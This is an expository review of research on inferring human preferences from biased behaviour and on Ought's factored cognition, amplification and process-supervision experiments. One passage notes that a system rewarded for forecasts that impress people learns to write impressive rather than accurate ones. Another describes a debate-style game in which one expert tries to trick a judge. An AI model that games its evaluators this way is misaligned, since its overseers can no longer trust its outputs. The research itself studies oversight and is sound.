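When the person was both noisy and a hyperbolic discounter, assuming only noise lowered the score by more than 20 points, a serious loss that supports the argument. But for discounters without noise, the network that assumed a perfect planner did about as well as it did for people who really were perfect planners. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because the person usually reaches the best square in the end, and knowing which square that is gets a planner most of the reward. Misjudging the noise lowered the score far more, to 9.

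Ignoring a bias therefore does more harm when the bias changes where people end up. It would matter much more for Alice, who set out for the vegetarian cafe but ate donuts, than for Beth, who took a detour around the donut shop but still got to the cafe.

### Where the models of error came from

Few dispute that people err in patterns. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, refer to dozens of biases that researchers have reported over four decades. But they point out that some apparent biases arise because participants in an experiment have different goals from the ones the experimenter intended. This is awkward for anyone inferring preferences, because they were trying to find out whether an odd choice reflects a mistake or a different goal.

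Evans and colleagues credit the psychiatrist George Ainslie for hyperbolic discounting and cite the economist David Laibson's 1997 paper on it. They take the distinction between naive and sophisticated agents from a 1999 paper by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin.

Economists had also inferred preferences from choices. In the slides for his 2016 conference talk, Evans listed inverse reinforcement learning under the same heading as structural estimation, the economists' name for fitting a model of decision-making to observed choices. The cognitive scientists Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, trace this approach to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1973 work, which used the same exponential formula as softmax.

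Much of the theory of mistakes caused by limited time and computing power came from AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and others worked out how a machine should reason when it can't reason perfectly. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better. Psychologists later applied this standard to people. Russell also posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, but the early methods for inferring rewards didn't use the theory of limited reasoners.

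The two lines of research came together in 2015 at a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop was for computer scientists who worked on bounded optimality and psychologists and neuroscientists who used it to study the mind. Evans and Goodman presented the companion paper to the 2016 study there.

Tom Griffiths, whose work the workshop's organizers cited, took a different route into AI safety from the Oxford group. He was a psychologist at Berkeley and one of the investigators at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) when Russell, a computer scientist, founded it in 2016. He has since moved to Princeton. Lieder and Griffiths object that psychologists have proposed so many mental shortcuts that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. They would rather work out how best to use a limited mind and derive people's errors from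 that. This is an alternative to writing flaws into a planner one at a time.

The 2016 study combined the economists' discounting, false beliefs and route planning in a single inference, which none of the machine learning methods described above did.

### Flawed planners, nested minds and human judges

Crediting the group with explicit models of how people reason can mean several things, but most naturally it refers to planners with named flaws, such as a naive discounter. Machine learning researchers had only a few such models in 2015, and used them mostly to make methods robust to bad examples. The group's contribution is clearest in these models.

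Stuhlmüller's nested programs and the helping and hindering experiment were impressive work on how people reason about each other, but the walkers in the 2016 study are alone. AI researchers also had their own models of such reasoning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in their game between a human and a robot, a person who acts as if alone, as the classical methods assume, does not play optimally. A good human player sometimes does something inefficient because it teaches the robot what to value. That is real reasoning about another mind, though the human in their game is an ideal player who never gives in to temptation.

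The group also brought the practice of testing models against human judgments. Machine learning researchers usually checked their methods against simulated agents whose rewards they had chosen, or, like Ziebart and colleagues, against what people did next. They had seen tests against human judgments, since NIPS had published the 2009 helping and hindering paper and the study by Jern and colleagues, which compared models with people's inferences about one another's preferences. They mostly didn't adopt the practice, which is understandable because a model's agreement with bystanders proves little.

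### Who used the 2016 study

Shah and colleagues made the most substantial use of the study up to 2021. They modeled their naive, sophisticated and shortsighted agents on it and illustrated time inconsistency with the same choice between $100 and $110. But they used these agents to test their rival approach, which learns the biases from data. Filan, one of the textbook's authors, interviewed Shah about the work for his podcast (Filan, 2020).

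Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, cite the 2016 study more briefly, as a way of learning from "various psychology-inspired algorithms". They study people who are still learning how their surroundings work. Suppose Sally is using a new vending machine whose two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random. If she already knows this, her choice of button doesn't show which fruit she prefers. If she is still learning, she may press a button, get an apple, and press the same button again, which suggests that she likes apples.

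Giles and Chan also tested an observer who mistook a learner for someone with fixed habits. In a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, this observer gave the true one a probability only slightly above the 4% expected from a random guess, even after 181 walks.

Both papers came out of Berkeley, where Filan was also a student, and Giles was at CHAI. Neither repeated the 2016 experiments with human judges. Shah and colleagues list the lack of real people as a core limitation of their work, and Giles and Chan explain that they used simulations because nobody has access to a real person's true rewards. Some of the study's ideas also stayed in the laboratories they came from. Giles and Chan mention work from Tenenbaum's and Mansinghka's groups at MIT, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, on inferring the goals of people who plan imperfectly.

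Other researchers modeled structured errors in different ways. Shah and colleagues list work by Majumdar and colleagues (2017) on people who are sensitive to risk, and by Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) on people who misunderstand how the system they control behaves. Laidlaw and Russell started from inverse decision theory, which earlier researchers had developed to study doctors' treatment decisions.

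In the main example, an emergency-room doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If c is the cost of treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c is the cost of missing a real heart attack, the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who treats at 10% but not at 5% must have a c between those two figures, so she considers a missed heart attack 9 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every case were obvious, her decisions would provide no information about c.

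Laidlaw and Russell then let the doctor make a systematic mistake, such as ignoring part of the patient's record. They borrowed their description of this mistake from machine learning theory, where a learner may have to choose from a restricted set of rules. They show that, under certain conditions, an observer can still work out c without knowing in advance which information the doctor ignores.

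## When the model of the person is wrong

The 2016 study could recover an agent's preferences because its list of candidate agents included some that made the same kind of mistake. But the program will pick the best fit from its list even if no candidate resembles the real person. This is misspecification, where a wrong model of the person can fit their behavior well and still give the wrong preferences. In February 2017 Evans and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published an essay on the problem, *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They still considered inverse reinforcement learning a promising way to teach machines human values, but they thought it had pitfalls that weren't obvious.

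### Good predictions, wrong preferences

An algorithm that infers preferences can be tested only against people's actions, because nobody observes the preferences themselves. A mistake about preferences therefore goes uncorrected unless it also makes the algorithm's predictions of those actions less accurate.

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal and exactly the right plan does better, but one with the right goal and a slightly wrong plan can do worse. If the enjoyment model gives boring work a 99% probability every day, it gives the whole record a probability of 0.99^99 × 0.01, or about 0.0037. If the model with the slightly wrong plan gives each day's actual behavior a probability of 94%, it gives the record 0.94^100, or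 about 0.0021. The evidence then favors the enjoyment model. The mistake shows up only when circumstances change, for example when a shortcut to the goal opens up and the enjoyment model predicts that the person will ignore it.

Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to reply that the details of someone's behavior usually reveal the goal, since people study differently for an exam than for fun. But they point to language modeling as a warning. Linguists had good grounds for thinking that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word at the time treated text as a flat sequence.

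The model can also be wrong about what people are able to do. If we think someone had an option they didn't have, we may conclude that they were keen to avoid it. Even deciding what counts as an action involves assumptions. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, software that labels actions in videos has to classify the blow somehow, and its label determines whether the reflex counts as evidence of the pilot's values.

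An observer can just as easily be wrong about what people know. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective, they may believe it works, want its side effects, or have picked up the wrong pill. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an algorithm that ignores forgetting might infer that they like resetting passwords.

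Long-term plans are hard to follow partly because internet companies mostly have short records of many people. The companies that do track the same users for years see only what those users do online. Such a company may know that a student read course notes every evening, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship.

Steinhardt and Evans considered several remedies. One is to concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to preferences, such as what the person does on day 100, but that helps only if someone already knows which predictions those are. Another is to collect cleaner data, such as computer logs of exactly what a user saw and clicked. But such logs leave out people who rarely use computers, and they are poor evidence about things like physical activities. A more radical idea is to predict what people would choose after careful reflection, with time to think, expert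 advice or a trial period, on the theory that such choices are closer to their real values. They thought it would still be hard to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm.

More data of the ordinary kind would not be enough to correct a wrong model of a person. One example is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior across a wide range of imagined circumstances, so standard inverse reinforcement learning would never reject it.

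### Three accounts of one smoker

Fred, the textbook's smoker, can show how completely the accounts can agree. He smokes on 29 days out of 30. Here are three people he might be:

- **The contented smoker** likes smoking. It is worth 2 to him, and he chooses by the softmax rule with alpha at 1.68.
- **The tempted smoker** would rather quit. Smoking gives him 10 units of pleasure today and costs him 16 tomorrow, a net loss of 6. He discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so at the moment of choice tomorrow's cost counts for only half, and smoking seems to be worth 10 − 8 = 2. The evening before, it seemed to be worth 10/2 − 16/3, or about −0.3, so he resolved not to smoke.
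- **The contrary smoker** does the opposite of what he values. Smoking is worth −2 to him, but his alpha is −1.68, so he takes the worse option more often.

| Account | Real value of smoking to Fred | Softmax exponent | Chance that he smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 2 | 1.68 × 2 = 3.4 | 0.97 |
| Tempted | −6 | 1.68 × (10 − 8) = 3.4 | 0.97 |
| Contrary | −2 | −1.68 × (−2) = 3.4 | 0.97 |

An assistant that believed Fred was the contented smoker would keep him supplied with cigarettes, while one that accepted either of the other accounts would help him quit. Watching him smoke for another month wouldn't help it decide which account is right.

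We also know that Fred has tried to quit several times, which fits the tempted smoker much better than the contented one. But someone defending the contented-smoker explanation could add that Fred also enjoys making resolutions. They could even say that in every situation Fred most wants to do exactly what he does, which would fit anything he did. Someone defending the contrary-smoker explanation could likewise say that Fred always picks what he hates most.

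### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

These repairs look contrived, and the usual way to reject contrived explanations is Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether the principle works here.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. A pair fits if p(R) equals the person's behavior. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

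Without further assumptions, every reward function fits Fred's behavior. For any behavior there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior, so Fred might love cigarettes, hate them, or care only about stamps. This ambiguity is worse than those in the restaurant example, where adding 100 to every utility was harmless and more varied choices could resolve some of the others. More data can't resolve this one, because the observer has already seen everything Fred does. Whatever a machine then does on Fred's behalf, some reward function that fits his behavior makes its error at least half as bad as the worst one possible.

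Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They consider three contrived accounts that would fit anyone: the person has no preferences and just behaves this way, the person wants only to do whatever they in fact do, or the person hates whatever they do and always picks the worst option. To build any of these, a programmer can start from the simplest account that fits, run its planner on its reward function to get the behavior, and add a few lines. So a contrived account is never more than a few lines longer than the simplest one, and a preference for simplicity does little to rule it out.

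Similarly, if you flip the sign of every reward in the true account and have the planner pursue the lowest total instead of the highest, the behavior stays the same. The reversed account is about as simple as the original, because finding the lowest total takes no more code than finding the highest. Researchers therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

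They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the contrived ones, which would mean that Occam's razor favors the wrong answer. This conjecture is the weakest part of the paper. One of their reasons is that a sensible account has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much that person will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. But a complete description of behavior has to reproduce these effects too. If Fred's brain works roughly like the tempted smoker's planner, the shortest program that reproduces his behavior may well contain that planner, though the reversed account would still be a problem.

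### Evidence from outside the behavior

Mindermann and Armstrong call their result "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Since the result applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior. Assuming that people rarely aim for what they like least rules out the contrary smoker, and also taking Fred's attempts to quit at face value rules out the contented one.

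Looking inside the person can also help. A longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. This works only if we know what the parts of the code represent, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

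In Shah and colleagues' 2019 experiment, even a weak assumption about how people plan made a large difference. Averaged across twelve kinds of simulated person, networks that learned how the person plans from tasks with known rewards earned 90% of the best possible total, compared with 80% for networks that assumed softmax noise and 67% for those that assumed perfect planning. A network with no known rewards earned 86% when it started by assuming that people plan almost perfectly and then adjusted. Without that starting assumption it earned 3%, about what Mindermann and Armstrong's result would lead one to expect. Learning did worse for people who did plan perfectly, with the best-informed network earning 87% and an exact planning program 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss dwarfed the benefit of learning. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact program, which always assumed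 perfect planning, averaged only 72% across all twelve kinds.

Researchers can also intervene instead of just watching. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone playing slot machines while an observer sees which machine they choose but not what it pays. Suppose a machine pays out 40% of the time and the player mistakes a third of the losses for wins. To the player it seems to pay out 60% of the time (0.4 + 0.6/3), so they behave exactly like an unbiased player at a machine that pays out 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer cannot tell the two apart, however long they watch.

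Confirmation bias is different because a player who has it discounts losses more the surer they are that a machine is good. If the observer makes the machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased player will give up on it, while a biased player who was already confident will probably keep playing. This reveals the bias, but it requires rigging the machine, and the same test can fail for the simpler bias.

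### The promise to clean the house

*Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, October 2018) reported an interview with Evans about the project. Evans said that one of its results was "realizing that this is very difficult", along with understanding why. He gave the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a friend's last-minute invitation to a party, and asked whether this is a bias or the person values living for the moment.

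The 2016 model could represent you as a naive discounter who really prefers a clean house, but only because it is designed to treat the undiscounted total as the person's real preference and the pull of the moment as a distortion. Someone who thinks unplanned evenings are among the best things in life might say that the promise was the mistake. Both interpretations predict that you will go to the next party.

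Asking you might not settle it either. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that even the order of the questions changes what people report about their own values. In Fred's case, most of us would side with the person who keeps trying to quit, but reasonable people would disagree about the party, and you might not know the answer yourself. Christiano had already written that the question might turn out not to be well defined.

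This undermines the most ambitious part of the program, in which Evans and Stuhlmüller had planned to ask whether a machine could learn all human values from people's behavior. Behavior alone isn't enough, because someone has to say what counts as a mistake, and for much of life there is no agreed answer.

### Narrow problems with known biases

The difficulty matters much less when researchers know which mistakes people tend to make at a particular task and agree that they are mistakes. A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can go for one of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from their path which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

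Researchers disagree about how accurate the model has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a model can predict a person's behavior almost perfectly and still lead to very large errors about their preferences. But their proof relies on a person whose behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer saw, which they think is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition, they prove that the expected error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model. In small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including a test with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors about preferences.

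Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors. If smoking is worth 0.01 to Fred and a program infers −0.01, its estimate is very close but leads to the opposite advice. An estimate of 100 would be far off, yet the advice would be the same as for the true value. Skalse and Abate instead ask whether the inferred and real preferences rank courses of action in the same order. By that measure, they conclude that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This is a good reason to test inferred preferences directly, even when a model predicts behavior well.

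Work on particular biases has continued. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds attention to the model of the person, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats some irrational behavior as the result of imperfect memory and gives a method for inferring what that memory is like. This method assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and its authors doubt that their memory model is rich enough for realistic people. By 2018, Evans and Stuhlmüller had largely moved on to studying how to break careful reasoning into small steps.

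## From observed choices to careful judgments: the work at Ought

Evans and Stuhlmüller moved, roughly, from inferring people's preferences from their behavior to predicting what people would conclude after careful thought. For example, to learn whether you value a clean house over a last-minute party, an observer could try to predict what you would conclude after thinking it over for a few hours, instead of watching what you do. Inferring preferences from behavior requires a theory of people's mistakes, and the researchers' theory covered only a few. Someone who thinks a decision over carefully will correct some mistakes themselves, including ones that no researcher has modeled.

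A revealed preference is what someone's choices imply about their wants, given a model of how they choose. A quick opinion is what they say when asked on the spot. A deliberative judgment is the conclusion they would reach with enough time to reason, look things up and consult others. Fred, the smoker, reveals a preference for smoking on 29 days out of 30, and during a craving he might say that one more cigarette won't hurt. After an evening thinking about his health and his earlier attempts to quit, he would probably conclude that he should stop.

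In the slides for a talk, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans called such conclusions slow judgments and described an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after making one. Nobody then has to sort Fred's actions into preferences and errors, but someone still has to decide what counts as good deliberation. Fred may reach different conclusions after an hour with a doctor than after an hour with a friend who smokes. People can also think for a long time and only become surer of what they already wanted to believe.

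### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Careful judgments take a long time to collect. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a hypothetical judgment that takes five hours of thought and research and yields a single training example. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and training on both. A student's rating of a video lecture after 30 seconds is a reasonable guide to their considered rating if the sound is bad, but a poor one if the lecture is well presented and full of errors.

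They also had a safety motive. Some researchers had proposed building AI systems that do what a person would do at each step, instead of pursuing goals they are given. Evans and colleagues thought this was promising only if the systems imitated careful judgments, and cited their own papers on biased agents. An accurate imitation of Fred's everyday behavior would keep buying cigarettes. A system that made thousands of careful, humanlike judgments a second could be far more capable than any person, while people could still follow its reasoning.

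To test the idea, they designed two tasks. In the Fermi task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another without looking anything up. One question was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Moscow has more than 12 million people, so any angle of two degrees or more makes the answer no, and someone who notices this can answer without calculating the angle. In the Politifact task, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They could search the web, and the verdicts of professional fact-checkers served as the correct answers.

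For each Fermi question, people had 15 seconds to enter a probability, another 60 to change it, and another 180 after that. For Politifact questions, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media because they couldn't find a way to pay online workers that discouraged both cheating and answering 50% to everything. They collected 18,577 Fermi judgments from 619 people and 7,974 Politifact judgments from 594 people. In each task, the median person answered only five questions.

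The algorithms had to predict a given person's slow judgment on a given question. The table gives their mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better. The researchers also hid most of the slow judgments during training to see how far fast judgments could replace them.

| Method | Fermi, all slow judgments available | Fermi, 3% available | Politifact, all available | Politifact, 3% available |
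|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network that learns about people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Standard method for predicting ratings from similar people's ratings | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Regression on everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

Compared with always predicting 50%, the best method cut the error by 29% on the Fermi task but only 10% on Politifact. When just 3% of the slow judgments were available, the best methods kept about two thirds of the Fermi improvement. The researchers found that fast and slow judgments were too similar for this seemingly encouraging result to be a good test of the plan to use fast judgments. People often gave nearly their final answer straight away, so an algorithm given the fast judgments already had close approximations of the slow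 ones.

The regression did as well as anything else, although it ignored both who was answering and what the question said. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that their data set was flawed. They couldn't tell differences in participants' skill from noise, and couldn't rule out that the best two thirds were equally good. They also had fewer than 2,500 questions per task, too few for an algorithm to learn to tell from the wording which questions people find hard. They recommended harder tasks, many more judgments per person, and answers richer than a single probability.

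Even the longest judgments took at most eight minutes, far less than a jury's deliberation or five hours of fact-checking. Both tasks were also limited to questions of fact. The researchers had planned a third task about what people value, in which machine learning researchers would judge how useful a paper was to their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

### Ought and Paul Christiano

Stuhlmüller had by then founded Ought as a nonprofit to "leverage machine learning to help people think", according to *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy's account of its first grant to the organization. He believed people would eventually use AI mainly to help them deliberate and make wise decisions, and thought a concrete plan for this would be easier to criticize and improve than a general hope.

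Much of the theory came from Paul Christiano, who in 2015 had doubted that anyone could infer people's goals from their behavior. He proposed instead building AI systems out of human reasoning that people could check. He sat on Ought's board with Evans, suggested strategies for its experiments, and gave $900,000 of the $3.8 million in donations that Ought (2020) announced that February. Open Philanthropy, which gave most of the rest, employed him as a technical advisor and cited its trust in his judgment as one reason for its first grant to Ought. Support from Ought's two main donors therefore depended partly on Christiano's judgment of an idea he had developed himself.

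### How to split a question

Factored cognition means splitting a hard reasoning task into small steps, each done by someone who sees only a part of the whole. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) includes the question of how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. One way to split it is this:

1. A person receives the question and doesn't know the answer. They see that dividing the frog's volume by the volume of one of its cells would give an estimate, so they ask two other people for those volumes.
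2. The person asked for the frog's volume splits the task again and asks for its length, width and height. Suppose the answers are 8, 2.5 and 2 millimeters. Treating the frog as a box, they reply that its volume is 40 cubic millimeters.
3. The person asked about the cell looks up a typical size and replies with, say, 2,000 cubic micrometers. They don't need to know why anyone is asking.
4. The first person converts the units, divides, and answers 20 million.

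If the result is wrong, someone can check each step to find the error. A box might be too crude a shape for a frog, or the person in step 3 might have given a cell's diameter instead of its volume. Errors are much harder to find in an estimate that one person made by intuition.

Ought introduced the larger ambition with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its reply immediately. You could answer much harder questions this way than you could alone. Christiano calls this step amplification. If each copy can call on 100 copies of its own, you have 10,100 assistants, who can do about 2,500 hours of work, or over a year of full-time work for one person. Another level would multiply the hours by about 100.

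Adding level after level would take too many resources, so Christiano's proposal includes a second step, distillation. Developers train a fast machine learning system to predict the answers of a person working with 100 assistants. They then replace the assistants with copies of the system. If the training has worked, a person with 100 copies can do what two full levels of assistants did before, using about the same resources as one level. The developers train a new system on this stronger team's answers and repeat the process.

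The safety argument is that the overseer is always a person plus many copies of the latest system, so it should stay more capable than the next system it trains. The proposal could fail at either step. A distilled system might copy the team's answers on familiar questions but go wrong on others, and carry the error into the next round. Or hard thinking might be impossible to split into 15-minute pieces, however many assistants there are. In their 2018 grant abstract, published by the Future of Life Institute, Evans and Stuhlmüller described plans to study the second possibility, using people in place of AI systems because the systems weren't yet good enough.

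### Reasoning in pieces

The experiments began with reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from organizations such as OpenAI. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of a question. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the participants finished only a few. The staff thought participants could probably learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

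In a looser experiment, people worked one after another on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes, then left notes for the next person. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time, so the failures don't show much about splitting up the work. Fifteen of the puzzles also received fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work each.

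In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them check answers in pieces, an approach it called factored evaluation. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or an AI system can already give good answers, people don't need to reproduce its method as long as they can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

In the new experiments, a judge had to say what a critic thought of a music album, but could read only 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it gave answers, one honest and one meant to trick the judge, and neither expert could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six further questions. The experts gave competing answers to each, and another judge had to choose between them under the same rules.

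These games grew very large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision. Ought had hoped players would discover good strategies through practice, but they mostly found tricks suited to music reviews and the game's rules. The staff wrote that they hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably. They decided to develop the strategies themselves and test them on much smaller arguments.

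### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) reported the results of that test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert on Ought's staff read a film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and the expert argued for it in either case, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the argument.

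Each judge saw only one step of the argument and rated how likely it was to hold. For some steps, the judge read a subclaim with its quotations, and for others, the judge assumed that all the subclaims were true and rated the main claim. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The researchers analyzed arguments for 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and collected 2,722 judgments, including some on simpler versions of the same arguments.

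In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges had to go on | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations, in one step | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Subclaims and quotations, in about four steps | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With subclaims, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true. But the researchers chose the settings for each condition after seeing the data, which can make results look much better. For example, judges who saw only the claim and knew nothing about the review were right about 20 of 51 claims when they had to guess true or false, yet settings picked afterward gave 55% accuracy for that condition. The results also changed a lot with the settings. The best version with subclaims passed a step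 only if nearly every judge rated it above 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which required about three quarters of the judges to rate a step above 50%, precision fell from 0.91 to 0.60 and accuracy fell to 0.59.

Four steps were also not clearly better than one, although the proposal depends on deeper arguments working better. The researchers pointed out that some judges in the four-step version saw more text, that the people who wrote the claims knew the purpose of the experiment, and that some participants judged several steps of the same argument.

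Requiring every step to pass also rejects more true claims as arguments grow. If each sound step has an 80% chance of passing, a four-step argument for a true claim passes only about 41% of the time, close to the recall that Ought found. The researchers hoped eventually to use arguments five levels deep. With three subclaims under every claim, such an argument has 121 steps, and even if each sound step passed 99% of the time, a true claim would pass only about 30% of the time. Deeper arguments need either far more reliable judgments or a less strict way to combine them.

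### Language models take over the steps

Ought had been trying to automate the splitting of questions since 2019. Its staff trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to break up ones such as which role an actress who once played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. The system looked up the parts on Google and answered about 30% of such questions correctly. On numerical questions like the one about the frog, its steps matched a person's 15% of the time.

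By 2023 language models could do many of the small steps themselves. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Ought that Stuhlmüller co-wrote, describes how to improve a program made up of many calls to a language model. A developer runs the program on questions with known answers, finds the step that went wrong, splits or rewrites it, and tries again. The researchers also built a tool that shows developers the model's input and output for every call.

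They called this approach process supervision, in which people check how a system reaches an answer instead of rewarding it for answers they like. This matters most when nobody can check the answer. It may take decades to find out whether a long-range forecast was right, so a system rewarded for forecasts that impress people will learn to write impressive ones.

They tried the method on Elicit, Ought's research assistant. At the time, Elicit answered questions about a paper by having a language model answer from the paragraph that looked most relevant.

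| Question | Number of test answers | Existing method | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Various questions about papers on language processing | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These are large improvements, though the rise from 25% to 65% is a change from five correct answers to 13. A simple rule that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% on the first question but 10% on the second.

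For the placebo questions, the researchers wrote a program modeled on their own reasoning. It identified the groups in the trial, asked whether any looked like a placebo group, and asked whether participants could have told which group they were in. It also asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers. The researchers examined the record of calls and found that almost all of the improvement on the first question came from asking about every paragraph, while the part that most resembled human reasoning added very little.

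Most of the gains in the paper came from helping the model find information in a long text, so the advantage should shrink as models get better at reading whole papers. Reppert and colleagues themselves wrote that without better tools, training on outcomes would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". Their developers also always had the correct answers, so the experiments show that a person can debug a program of small steps, but don't test whether a person could supervise one on a problem they couldn't solve.

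### What came from cognitive science

Cognitive science has a modest place in the founders' account. In a talk, Stuhlmüller proposed studying how people tackle open-ended questions to train machines to answer them. In 2019 the staff wrote that a background in probability and logic helps people devise ways to split questions, and they recruited ten academics to review their experiments. Long Ouyang, who had also trained with Goodman, gave regular feedback. The staff credited amplification to Christiano, who was not a cognitive scientist.

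The rest is inference from how similar the work looks. Agents in the textbook plan using a function that calls itself on smaller problems, and `dp.cache` stores the answers for reuse. Ought's prototype Affable worked in much the same way, except that people supplied the answers. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, tested it on expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. After someone had worked through two small examples, the stored answers were enough to evaluate every later expression automatically. Distillation also resembles an algorithm in Stuhlmüller's doctoral thesis that learned a fast method from the answers of slow ones. His training quite likely made Christiano's proposal look natural to him, but his thesis isn't evidence that the proposal came from there.

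The purpose of the experiments on people had also changed. Cognitive scientists want a model that reasons as people do, mistakes included, whereas Ought wanted people to reason in a way they would endorse on reflection, even if nobody ordinarily thinks like that. Ought could also check its results more directly than researchers could in the 2016 preference study, because an expert who had read the whole film review could say whether a claim about it was true.

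### Thinking that doesn't split

Critics of factored cognition can object that a lot of good thinking isn't a series of steps. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve a problem partly because of a feel for the subject built up over hundreds of pages. A helper who sees the problem for 15 minutes doesn't have that feel. People also give up on a puzzle and find the answer in the shower the next morning, without being able to say where it came from.

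In one of the film reviews Ought used, Ebert describes a decent woman named Ruth who meets one unpleasant person after another, including a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph gives readers the sense that he likes the film, though no single sentence conveys much about its quality. In such a case, an expert who is right about the review has nothing short to quote, and a judge who sees only short quotations will reject a true claim.

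One reply is that factored evaluation doesn't require experts to break their thinking into parts. A mathematician can find a proof by intuition as long as someone else can check it line by line. This works well for mathematics and Sudoku, but the paragraph about Ruth is a problem for checking as well as for solving. Ought answered that larger arguments would have room for such nuances. They might, but they would also contain more steps at which a judge could go wrong.

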